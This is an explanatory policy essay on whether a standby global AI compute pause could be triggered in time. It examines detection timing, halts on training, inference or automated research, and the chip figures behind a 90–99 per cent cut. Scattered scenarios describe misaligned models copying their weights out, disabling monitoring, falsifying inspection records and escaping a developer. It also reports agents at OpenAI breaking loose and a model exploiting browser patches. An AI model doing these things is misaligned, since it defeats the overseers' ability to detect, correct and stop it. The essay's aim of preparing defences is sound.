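# Could a standby global compute pause be triggered before a misaligned AI becomes uncontainable?

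## The proposal for a standby compute pause

A standby compute pause is a proposed emergency measure against dangerous artificial intelligence. Governments would prepare the means to switch off most of the world's AI computing power, but use them only if strong evidence appeared that humans were losing control of an AI system. The pause would last a year or two. Nobody has built such a mechanism. Vitalik Buterin (2025) sketched one in a few paragraphs of *d/acc*, a long essay on technology policy. Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and holds no post at an AI company or in government, but his sketch is specific enough to test because it states how much computing power to cut, for how long, and the reason for each.

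### How AI systems run, and how control could fail

In AI, "compute" means computing power, which now comes mostly from specialised chips, thousands of them to a data centre. Developers use these chips to train a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting it until its outputs improve. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the weights. Running the finished model is called inference. Someone loads the weights onto chips, and the model answers questions, writes code or operates other software.

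Anyone with a copy of an AI model's weights and enough hardware can run it, so closing one data centre stops the model only if there is no copy elsewhere. Running a single copy also takes far less hardware than training the model did, so a compute cut that ended every large training run could still leave many finished models running.

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Developers shape a model's behaviour in training, but they cannot reliably determine its aims. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, go further and say that the field does not know how to inspect the motives of advanced systems even in principle. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has long warned about AI smarter than people. They use "loss of control" to mean the extreme case, in which AI disempowers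 humanity in pursuit of its own goals. The term also covers the earlier stage, when human oversight no longer adequately constrains a system but people might still regain control.

Barnett and Scher think loss of control is the default result of building superintelligence (AI far better than human experts at every kind of thinking) soon. Many people in the field would put the odds lower. The case for a standby mechanism depends only on loss of control being possible, and on people possibly noticing while they can still act.

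### A fallback for someone who prefers defence

Before Buterin proposed slowing AI down, he argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that some technologies can offset the harm that others do. He called his programme d/acc, for defensive acceleration. It would speed up whatever makes people harder to attack, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software, without handing more power to a central authority. He distrusts general slowdowns because he thinks that delay has large downsides and that whoever cheats gets ahead.

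The criticism he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They told him the world could build all these defences in half a century, but it might have only three years until AI of roughly human ability and another three until superintelligence. In that case, they argued, speeding up beneficial technology would not be enough, and someone would also have to slow down dangerous technology.

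Buterin took the point seriously because he thinks an AI might take over by hacking the world's computers, releasing an engineered plague, or persuading people to trust it or distrust each other. Each route has a matching defence, but each defence takes years to spread through hospitals, power grids and ordinary software. A superintelligence that arrived before then would face a world only partly defended. On this view, a pause would supplement these defences by giving them time to spread.

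Barnett and Scher are more pessimistic about defence. They expect some technologies, above all biological weapons, to remain much easier to use for attack than to defend against. If they are right, a year or two of frantic preparation would leave the world better protected but still not safe, and the pause would have to lead into something longer. Much of the disagreement about how long to pause is over whether defence can catch up with attack.

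Even in the worst case, where strong AI is perhaps five years away, Buterin would start with legal liability. He would let victims sue the users of a harmful AI, the companies that deploy or develop it, and perhaps the owners of any equipment it hijacks. He would turn to the compute pause if he became convinced that liability was too weak. People who cite the proposal tend to omit that condition.

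The aim is to be able to cut the compute available worldwide by 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years. A 99 per cent cut would leave a tenth as much compute as a 90 per cent cut. The cut would apply to industrial-scale compute, meaning the AI chips in data centres, and would spare personal computers. The proposal deliberately stops short of a total halt so that governments don't need to put kill switches in laptops or coerce small countries into joining.

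He targets hardware partly because rules about models go out of date. SB-1047, a recent Californian bill, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a very strong one for about $6 million. AI has also depended on compute through several generations, and he thinks the early versions of any new approach depend on it most. So cutting compute by a factor of ten to a hundred might decide whether a runaway AI wins or loses a fast fight against the people trying to stop it.

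That last step is a guess, because nobody has seen such a conflict. Barnett and Scher, who also want to govern AI through chips, warn that better algorithms may greatly reduce the compute a dangerous system needs, and that untracked or scattered chips make this kind of governance harder. With better algorithms, a compute cut that would cripple one generation of models might only slow the next.

Buterin also worries about exemptions, because he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules. He proposes a mechanism inside the chips that would shut them down unless international bodies renewed their permission every week. It could only stop everyone or no one. If there must be limits, he wants them to bind everyone equally, rather than have the United States race to a decisive lead and then impose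 limits on China.

He has held to that principle since. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, attacks a strategy known as "Plan C", under which safety-minded AI companies race as far ahead as they can, pause among themselves when the danger is close, and use their lead to make their AI safe. The leading companies would control that pause and decide when it ends. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he would instead combine public access to models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. Public access to weights spreads power, which he wants, but it also makes a halt harder to enforce because many more people hold copies of capable models.

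Buterin justifies the length of the pause by claiming that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He gives no calculation, and the claim assumes that governments would spend the year preparing rather than arguing about when to switch the chips back on. He concedes that the pause can only be temporary, because a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. Coinlive reports that when a critic called the idea naive without military enforcement, Buterin agreed that the task was daunting and answered that nearly every proposal for handling strong AI is difficult.

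### Kill switch, pause and ban

People use "off switch" to mean at least three different things, and an example helps to separate them. Suppose a company finds that one of its models has copied its own weights to servers rented from another firm and that the copies are running.

A kill switch stops one model, system or facility. A company can use it to end every session of a model in its own data centres, but copies on rented servers keep running.

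A compute pause would also stop the rented servers, along with most other AI chips in the world, including those doing harmless work. Its advantage is that nobody would have to know where the copies are, provided they are on hardware that the pause covers. After a year or two, the chips would come back on under whatever new rules people had agreed on.

A standing ban on building superintelligence works much earlier, by keeping a model that dangerous from existing at all. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an international agreement of this kind, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and certain lines of research. The agreement would last until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk, which could be a very long time. People could keep using today's safe AI applications throughout, whereas a pause would interrupt most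 AI services for a short time.

In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a national moratorium on building data centres, probably the first member of Congress to do so (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). His concerns included jobs and children's development. Buterin disagreed on X, arguing that instead of slowing AI immediately, policymakers and engineers should build a "pause button" able to cut computing power by 90 to 99 per cent if the risks became acute (Basu, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*). He also wanted people to distinguish huge data centres from small or decentralised systems.

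A construction moratorium takes effect at once and limits how much compute exists in future, but every chip already installed keeps running, so it would not stop the escaped copies in the example above. A standby pause lets construction continue and does nothing until someone uses it. A country could adopt both. The moratorium would leave fewer new data centres for a later pause to cover, but it would not give anyone the power to stop the old ones. Sanders kept to a moratorium. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill, which his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presents as a "reasonable pause" in AI development for the safety of humanity.

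Barnett and Scher use clearer terms. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional capability that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI development and deployment around the world. A "Halt" is the use of that capability. A government can support building an Off Switch without deciding whether to support a Halt, and Barnett and Scher rely on this because they see too little political will for a Halt today. Governments also don't need to agree on how dangerous AI is, since the same capability would help against terrorism and other misuse.

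They divide a Halt into stages. Acute risk mitigation deals with the emergency itself, such as a misaligned AI that has copied itself out of its developer's systems. A short-term pause of months to years follows, and then a long-term moratorium that might last decades. Buterin's pause of one to two years fits the middle stage, but he also hopes the compute cut will help in the emergency. A cut that takes several weeks to arrive can still buy time for research, but to stop an AI that is already loose, it has to arrive before the AI has somewhere else to run.

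### The time test

A pause meant for a live emergency works only if people finish carrying it out before the AI becomes uncontainable. If time is counted from the misaligned AI's first real step towards escaping control, four quantities matter.

- Time to detect: from that first step until convincing evidence reaches the people responsible for acting on it.
- Time to decide: from then until someone with authority issues a valid order.
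- Time to execute: from the order until enough chips have stopped.
- Time to become uncontainable: from the same first step until the AI can keep running and acting whatever shutdown measures people can still take.

The pause comes in time only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to execute < time to become uncontainable.

Suppose, for illustration, that detection takes three weeks, the decision five days and the shutdown four days, for a total of thirty days. The pause would then stop an AI that needs forty days to become uncontainable, but not one that needs twenty-five. Stopping the second AI would require faster detection or a faster decision, because even an instant shutdown would come on day twenty-six.

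The summer of 2026 offers a real example of slow detection, or at least slow disclosure. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an essay marking a year since the book of the same name, AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. They started hacking other companies in July, but OpenAI didn't describe the events publicly until the end of that month, and a fuller and worse picture emerged in August. This account comes from hostile critics who believe superintelligence would kill everyone, and OpenAI's staff may have known a good deal before the public did. Still, a government that relied on public disclosure would have lost more than two months before it could begin to decide anything.

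Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats safe development as depending on progress in making AI safe, skill at judging how risky it is, and the ability to restrain it. A standby pause is a form of restraint, but it also depends heavily on judging risk because it must be triggered before a misaligned AI becomes uncontainable. Even if the pause mechanism works perfectly, officials with poor evidence will trigger it too late or when there is no threat.

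The time an AI would need to become uncontainable is the least known of the four. Officials can time a rehearsed decision and engineers can time the shutdown of a data centre, but nobody can safely test how long an AI able to escape for good would take to do so. The answer also depends on how well the developer guards the weights, how much hardware lies beyond the reach of the pause, and how many people would help the AI. The scope of the pause matters too, because a halt that covers only large data centres may miss an AI running on small private servers that a broader halt might reach.

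Forecasts of AI progress vary widely and are only a rough guide. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the gap between AI able to handle nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and AI that clearly surpasses the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25 per cent chance that the gap lasts less than a year, 50 per cent that it lasts less than four years and 75 per cent that it lasts less than ten. These are one person's odds, and they concern how capable AI gets, not how long an escape takes. An AI might become uncontainable well before it reaches the higher threshold. The range, from under one year to over ten, is also too wide to show how many weeks a government would have to trigger a pause.

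Fast AI progress shortens the time officials have to order a pause. AI that does AI research could help build better AI, which would do the research faster still, a feedback loop known in the field as an intelligence explosion. If one is under way, the system officials face when they sign the order may be much more capable than the one that set off the alarm. Their procedures would not speed up to match. Six weeks of deliberation would use about a ninth of a year's warning, but nearly half of a three-month warning.

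Governments may have some influence over how much time they have to prepare for an emergency. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies cap the share of compute they spend on making models more capable. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They call the estimate rough and think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. It would still give governments an extra year to build a standby pause before they needed it.

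## What to stop: training runs, automated research or running models

Buterin would cut industrial-scale compute whatever the chips were doing. Other proposals are narrower. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop only training runs above a set size. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, from the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a way to shut down both development and deployment. A narrow halt does less damage and is easier to agree on, but it can leave the model that caused the alarm running.

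A government could pause large training runs, inference, or automated AI research, in which finished models write code, run experiments and produce data to improve the next models.

| | Large training runs | Automated AI research | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What stops | More capable successors | AI's own work on improving AI | Running models, including a dangerous one |
| What keeps running | Every finished model | Services for users, and research by people | Training, unless the order covers it too |
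| What outsiders can see | A huge cluster at work | Very little | Busy chips, but not which model is on them |
| How fast it could stop | Fast, with few operators to instruct | Fast if the developer cooperates, slow if inspectors have to find it | Fast on a developer's own service, slower across other companies' clouds |
| Who is hurt | Developers and their investors | Developers | Everyone who relies on AI services |

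### Where the compute goes

AI companies spend a minority of their research and development compute on the final training runs that produce their released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, with about a tenth going to final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (text that models write for other models to learn from) and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took about 12 per cent at Z.ai and about 23 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies.

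Those are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. The sample is only three companies, and the error bars are wide.

Compute for research and development as a whole still cost more than compute for serving users. Epoch AI, the research group that published those figures, also estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40. The inference figure is less certain because Epoch AI worked it out from a reported profit margin. OpenAI spent a larger share on research in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's total spending on cloud compute that year at $6.8 billion, so the $5 billion for research and development was nearly three quarters of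 it.

The public figures for 2026 are totals that don't separate training and research from serving users. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, including other infrastructure. The share of compute used to serve users may well have grown since 2025, because the company's third-quarter revenue was more than eleven times that of a year earlier (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*).

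The leading developers use only part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably account for less than half.

If the five developers use half of the world's AI compute, spend 60 per cent of their share on research and development, and put between 10 and 23 per cent of that into final training runs, those runs would use about 3 to 7 per cent of the world's AI compute. This rough estimate combines ratios from different companies and years, so it could easily be off by a factor of two. Even at twice the estimate, stopping all these runs would cut compute by far less than the 90 per cent Buterin has in mind.

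### Large training runs

Al Ramiah and colleagues want to define the halt by the amount of computation in a run because a regulator can measure that before the model exists. Tests for dangerous abilities come later, and they miss any danger that nobody thought to test for. They note that two figures recur in regulatory proposals, 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) for a single run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster of chips.

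A cluster of that speed would need about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.45 kilowatts per chip, it would draw close to 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company. The run itself is easier to miss. At full speed, the cluster would perform 10²⁵ operations in 28 hours. Denain and Wu assume that chips manage 15 to 35 per cent of their top speed during the main phase of training, so the run would take between three and eight days. An inspector who visited once a month could miss it entirely, so a training halt needs continuous monitoring.

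The small number of sites does make a pause easier. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had computing power equal to 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025, when Anthropic's total supply was equal to a little over a million. A single order to that campus could therefore stop a large part of one leading developer's work.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, because better algorithms would soon make a fixed one too high. The panel would lower the threshold when a new model matched an older one on a broad set of tests after a smaller training run. That might work for a standing rule, but in an emergency the panel would be relying on data from the generation of models before the one that posed the danger.

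A training halt is least effective against models that are already trained. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) notes that once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments have to concentrate on inference, and tools that only restrict training matter much less.

A ban on training alone could even make matters worse. Forlini reports that Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns its workloads to chips across several cloud companies and four makes of chip. A developer with similar software could use the chips idled by a training ban to run more copies of its existing models. If one of those models were misaligned, the ban would have given it more hardware. To prevent this, the order would have to require developers to shut the chips down, not just stop training on them.

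### Running models

An inference halt acts directly on a dangerous finished model, but it has to reach more companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own clouds, and Epoch AI estimates that serving them this way used roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Microsoft also ran OpenAI's models, on chips that may have equalled as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI notes that developers may lack operational control over such chips, so an order only to the developer could leave many copies of the model running.

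It might be better to contact the cloud companies first, because they own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use and could cut it off without the developers' help. Smaller data centres and private owners of hardware matter most if copies of the AI have escaped.

Officials would also have to decide which models to stop. In ControlAI's international version of the kill switch, a government that found a system catastrophically dangerous would tell other governments how much computing power was used to train it, and everyone would shut down systems trained with a similar amount. Nobody would need to understand what had gone wrong inside the model. But the method would also shut down many harmless models, and it would miss a model that had reached the same abilities with less computing power through better algorithms.

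A broad inference halt hurts far more people than a training halt, because it interrupts software that businesses, hospitals and public offices may use every day. ControlAI proposes drills that shut down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months. These drills would also reveal which services had no fallback before a real halt took them away for months.

### Automated research and models that stay inside the company

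Running models now do much of the work of improving models. Stewart (2026) says in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is soaring. Deutscher reports that Anthropic expects its models will soon be able to "dramatically" accelerate AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the company's stock-market prospectus as a plan to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI. He says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. If he is right, a halt on automated research would stop the part of the business that developers are least willing to give up.

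Automated research blurs the line between training and inference. Suppose a thousand copies of a finished model propose changes to a training method, test each change by training a tiny model, and keep the changes that work. The copies are doing inference, though they serve no customers, and the tiny training runs fall far below any threshold. After a few months, the company may know how to train a much stronger model with a fraction of the compute, perhaps little enough to stay under the limit that a training halt enforces.

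Officials could stop the running copies of the AI, the experiments or both. If they stopped only the experiments, the AI could still write code and reason about new methods but could not test them at scale, so progress would probably slow a great deal. If they stopped only the copies, human researchers would still have plenty of chips for experiments but fewer ideas to try. A halt meant to keep research from accelerating out of control would work best if it covered both.

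The strongest model in use may be one the public has never seen, because companies use new models internally before releasing them and may never release some. A rule that takes effect when a model is released to the public does not apply to one that only the company's staff use, even if that model is writing the company's training code. The AI agents that broke loose at OpenAI in 2026 reportedly did so inside the company at first. A halt order would therefore have to cover any model running on the chips in question, whoever is using it.

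Deutscher reports that Anthropic is considering requiring people to review and approve certain research tasks that its models now carry out automatically. This would slow the research without switching off any chips and give staff a regular chance to notice problems, but the company could drop the requirement whenever it chose. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's position as accepting evaluators embedded in the company but refusing to slow down unless the whole industry does. Embedded evaluators could at least see how the company uses its models internally, but they would need to be able to report what they saw to a government.

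Barnett and colleagues list another option, which is to use the document that sets out how a model should behave to ban it from accelerating AI research. They see no technological hurdle to this. The ban might work well on an obedient model, but a misaligned model, the kind a standby pause is meant for, could ignore it.

### Telling the workloads apart

A halt that covers some uses of AI chips and exempts others works only if somebody can tell them apart. The developer's staff usually can, because the software that assigns jobs to chips records who started each job and why. Outsiders have to trust those records or find something they can measure themselves.

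Pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is fairly easy to recognise. Thousands of chips work in step on one job and constantly exchange results, so the traffic between them is heavy and their power use rises and falls together. Chips answering users work in many small, largely independent groups, and demand is higher during waking hours. Producing text a word at a time also keeps chips waiting for data from memory, while pre-training keeps them busy with arithmetic. Al Ramiah and colleagues think the ratio of arithmetic to memory operations and the speed of the links between chips could support secondary checks, but they consider both measures too complex and variable to trigger a pause.

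Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise. In this later phase of training, the model attempts a task many times, and the developer's software adjusts it towards the attempts that succeeded. Most of the computation can go into the attempts, which are inference, so from outside, the cluster may look much like one serving customers. Synthetic data poses the same problem, because producing it involves only inference and the training comes later.

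Physical measurements are almost useless for distinguishing research from ordinary use. A model puts nearly the same load on the chips whether it is fixing a bug in a customer's online shop or in its developer's training code. Only the account behind the request and the content of the work differ. An inspector would need access to both, and customers have good reasons to object to strangers reading their work.

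Barnett and colleagues grade how close each tool is to being usable. Controls applied at the data centre get the top grade, which means they face no technological hurdle. These include kill switches, limits on the links between chips, and sorting workloads by outside measurement. The grade covers the group as a whole and reflects whether people could put the tools in place, not how accurate an inspector using them would be. Chips designed to run models but not train them efficiently get the middle grade. Monitoring by software, by features inside the chip or by automated auditors gets the lowest grade, which means no working prototype exists. Barnett and colleagues add that software may be easier to subvert than the other methods.

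An inspector could probably catch a large pre-training run at a site under continuous watch, but would often be unsure about reinforcement learning. Separating research from customer traffic would require accurate records. This all assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the inspector. A developer that wanted to keep working during a halt could break a run into pieces or label research jobs as customer traffic. A misaligned model that helped maintain the record-keeping software might be able to falsify the records itself.

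### Which halt helps against which danger

Suppose engineers notice, partway through training a model, that it is probing the network it runs on. The company can deal with the immediate danger alone by stopping the run. A wider training halt makes sense if rivals are using similar methods and might get the same result. The halt would have to include reinforcement learning and other adjustments to finished models. Barnett and colleagues treat restricting this "post-training" as a separate capacity, and post-training can take so much less compute than training a new model that a high compute threshold would exempt it. The engineers would also have to lock away the saved versions of the model. Developers save the weights at intervals during a run and test them, so the model that was probing the network may already be running on other machines.

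Suppose a model already on sale begins switching off its operators' monitoring and hiding what it has done. A training halt would not stop this. The developer and the cloud companies could each withdraw the model from their services. If they act quickly and no copies have got out, that may be enough, and other companies' models could keep running. A general inference halt becomes worth the disruption if nobody knows where the copies are, or if other models show the same behaviour.

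AI-run research that accelerates out of human sight is the hardest of the three dangers to halt selectively. A training halt might block the final run of a much stronger successor, but by then the research may have made that run small enough to fall below the threshold. Closing public services would be very disruptive and leave the internal research running. Officials would have to stop research inference and experiments inside the companies, where they can see least, and would have to rely on company records. If they didn't trust those records, they would have to shut down the developers' clusters entirely, including the services they run for users.

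In an emergency, officials may not know which of these dangers they face. Barnett and colleagues describe two possible controls on compute after the first response to an emergency: shutting the chips off completely, or permitting only workloads that inspectors have verified. There is a good case for doing these in order, shutting everything off first and then restoring services one by one as their operators show what the chips are doing. Inspectors would still make mistakes, and someone might still pass off research as a hospital's software. But the chips would stay off when inspectors were unsure, so their doubt would usually keep a service offline rather than leave a dangerous model running.

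## How deep a cut, for how long, and how it would end

Even if inspectors could check every workload, officials would still have to decide how many chips may run during the pause and when to turn the rest back on. Buterin proposes cutting compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years. Enough data now exists on the world's AI chips to test both figures.

### What would keep running

Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. By this measure, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working stock at about 16 million at the end of 2025, assuming that chips enter service three months after sale. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and the same growth through 2026 would bring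 the stock to about 42 million. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that more than 60 very large sites account for 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 per cent of deployed compute. Those figures imply a total of 44 million as early as July, which is probably too high because companies are still building some of those sites.

Forty million is a reasonable round figure for December 2026. It could easily be wrong by half, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

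| | 90 per cent cut | 99 per cent cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100-equivalents left running | 4 million | 400,000 |
| A fleet of similar size | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI together, end of 2025 | OpenAI alone, end of 2024 |
| Time to repeat Grok 4's training run | 2 to 5 days | 3 to 7 weeks |
| Copies of a trillion-parameter model | 250,000 | 25,000 |
| Tasks those copies could do at once | 12.5 million | 1.25 million |

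A 99 per cent cut would still leave the world with about as much AI compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2024, based on fleet sizes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run for which Epoch AI lists a figure, about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, so the 400,000 left after a 99 per cent cut would have a combined top speed of about 8 × 10²⁰. At the 15 to 35 per cent of top speed that Denain and Wu assume for training, they would finish the run in three to seven weeks, or twice that in 16-bit arithmetic. Newer models have probably used more compute, because the amount used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year. But even a run five times the size of Grok 4's would take 15 to 35 weeks in 8-bit arithmetic, well within a one-year pause.

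That assumes all the remaining chips work together on one job. Suppose instead that every data centre keeps one chip in a hundred. The Amazon campus in Indiana, which Epoch AI more recently put at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, would have 7,000 left, and repeating Grok 4's training run there would take three to eight years. With one chip in ten, it would take four to nine months. A 90 per cent cut could therefore slow training more than a 99 per cent cut, if the 90 per cent cut scatters the remaining chips among owners who can't link them and the 99 per cent cut leaves them all in one place.

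The number of copies is harder to estimate, because developers don't publish the size of their leading models. The table assumes a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each. Each copy would fill the memory of about 13 H100s, or need 16 with some working space. The table also assumes that each copy handles 50 tasks at once. The true numbers could be several times higher or lower.

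Actual use gives a rough check. In 2025, OpenAI served around a billion people with about half its compute, or some 870,000 H100-equivalents based on its year-end fleet. At that rate, the remaining 1 per cent could serve more than 400 million people, if it did nothing else and they used AI as people did in 2025. That would help hospitals and other essential services, but it would also let a misaligned model that got control of the remaining chips work on over a million things at once.

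### How efficiency gains wear down a cut

AI gets cheaper every year, so a fixed number of chips can do more and more. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the work each chip can do rises at the same rate, a cut that leaves a fraction *r* of the chips loses its effect after

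ln(1/*r*) / ln 13 years.

About 0.9 years after a 90 per cent cut, or about 1.8 years after a 99 per cent cut, the remaining chips could do as much work, at the same level of ability, as the whole fleet could on the day the cut was ordered.

This is a fast case, because part of the fall in cost comes from new chips, which a pause would keep out of service. Epoch AI says AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective a year. Removing that improvement leaves a 10-fold annual gain. New chips have also become better suited to running models than their raw speed suggests. In Li's figures, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Removing that effect as well leaves about 5.7-fold.

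Most of the rest comes from software and from smaller models that match the scores of older, larger ones. Researchers find these improvements by running experiments and training models, so a deep cut would slow that work too, though nobody knows by how much. The last row of this table shows the case where each improvement takes twice as long.

| What the annual gain includes | Annual gain | Time to offset a 90 per cent cut | Time to offset a 99 per cent cut |
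| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 13-fold | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| Everything except cheaper chips | 10-fold | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Software and smaller models only | 5.7-fold | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |
| The same, with research at half speed | 2.4-fold | 2.7 years | 5.3 years |

Estimates of how fast the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls are uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites figures from about 3-fold a year on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, to 1,000-fold a year at some levels of performance. At 3-fold, falling costs would offset a 90 per cent cut in compute in about two years, and at 1,000-fold in four months. The cost of training, which produces more capable successors, may fall at a different rate.

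Buterin's two ranges, for the depth and length of the cut, fit together fairly well. If what each chip can do grows 10-fold a year, a 90 per cent cut keeps total capacity below its starting level for one year, and a 99 per cent cut does so for two. A 90 per cent cut would be too shallow for a two-year pause, because by the end the remaining tenth of the chips could do ten times as much as the whole fleet could at the start. Officials who began a two-year pause with a 90 per cent cut would have to deepen it during the pause.

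Even after better software has offset a cut, the world can do less AI work than it could have without one. Suppose software improves 10-fold a year and the stock of chips would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold. After one year of a 90 per cent cut, the world could do as much AI work as on the day the pause began, compared with 26 times as much without the pause.

Efficiency gains also move capable models onto hardware that the pause would not cover. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks. That is much sooner than Buterin's guess that a laptop will match today's supercomputers in about five years, though matching a model's test scores is easier than matching everything a supercomputer can do. But developers usually train these small models in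 data centres. If the pause stopped that training, published models would remain in circulation, and better ones would arrive much more slowly.

### The jump when the chips come back on

Critics often object that a pause creates an overhang. Factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas, so when the pause ends, developers can use all the accumulated chips and ideas at once. Progress that would have taken two years might then happen in a few months.

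The stock of chips could grow a great deal during a pause. If it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, 40 million H100-equivalents would become about 270 million after two years. A 99 per cent cut at the start would have left 400,000 running, so ending it in one step would multiply running compute nearly 700 times. Most of today's chips would still work, since Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of Nvidia's data-centre chips at three to six years.

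Such a jump would only return the world to roughly the amount of compute it would have had without a pause, but the speed of the increase would be dangerous. When models improve in small steps, developers have a chance to see a new kind of misbehaviour in a system too weak to do lasting harm. After a jump, they might first see it in a system strong enough to do such harm. Competition could also be tighter, because rivals may have caught up with a company that was six months ahead before the pause, leaving it less room to be careful.

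But the stockpile would probably be smaller than the trend suggests. Epoch AI reports that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year and takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. If their chips earned almost nothing during the pause, few of these companies could keep buying at that rate. Purchases would fall less if everyone knew when the pause would end, because a company that had stockpiled new chips by then would have a head start.

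Governments could also put newly made chips under the pause before they leave the factory, which they would need to do anyway to keep the cut from failing. Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 (You, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). That is five times what a 99 per cent cut would leave running. A few weeks of deliveries from Broadcom alone could double the compute left running if buyers were free to switch the chips on. A state outside the pause could also go on building its own chips.

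A stockpile of ideas is harder to prevent. Researchers can think, write and run small experiments with very little compute, and nobody could stop them without policing ordinary scientific work. But many ideas that look good in a small experiment fail in a large one. After the pause, researchers would have a long list of methods not yet tested at scale. Most would probably fail, and finding the good ones would take time.

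How much the overhang matters depends on what people do during the pause. Faster AI progress afterwards may be acceptable if they have learned to detect and contain a misaligned AI. If they have spent two years arguing, the pause will have made the next emergency more sudden without making them better prepared for it.

### Using the time

Investigators would first have to deal with the AI that caused the alarm by searching for copies, rebuilding any computers it had broken into, and working out how training had produced its behaviour. To explain the behaviour, they would probably need to run the model again in an isolated facility, so the pause would have to leave them some chips.

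A 99 per cent cut would leave 400,000 H100-equivalents, which is plenty for deliberately training flawed models and testing ways to detect the flaws. Epoch AI says that a million could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, so 400,000 could support a dozen or more. But a better understanding of how training shapes a model can also help people build a stronger one, so supervisors would have to know what each team was doing and decide which results it could share.

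Securing ordinary software would be another job during a pause. Developers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. Stewart reports that GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, used this method against six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Without human help, it built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. The same attack did not work on Chrome. A compute pause would not remove a model that is already public and this cheap to use, but browser makers could use the time to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. AI could help write and check those fixes, which is a reason to reserve part of the remaining compute for defenders.

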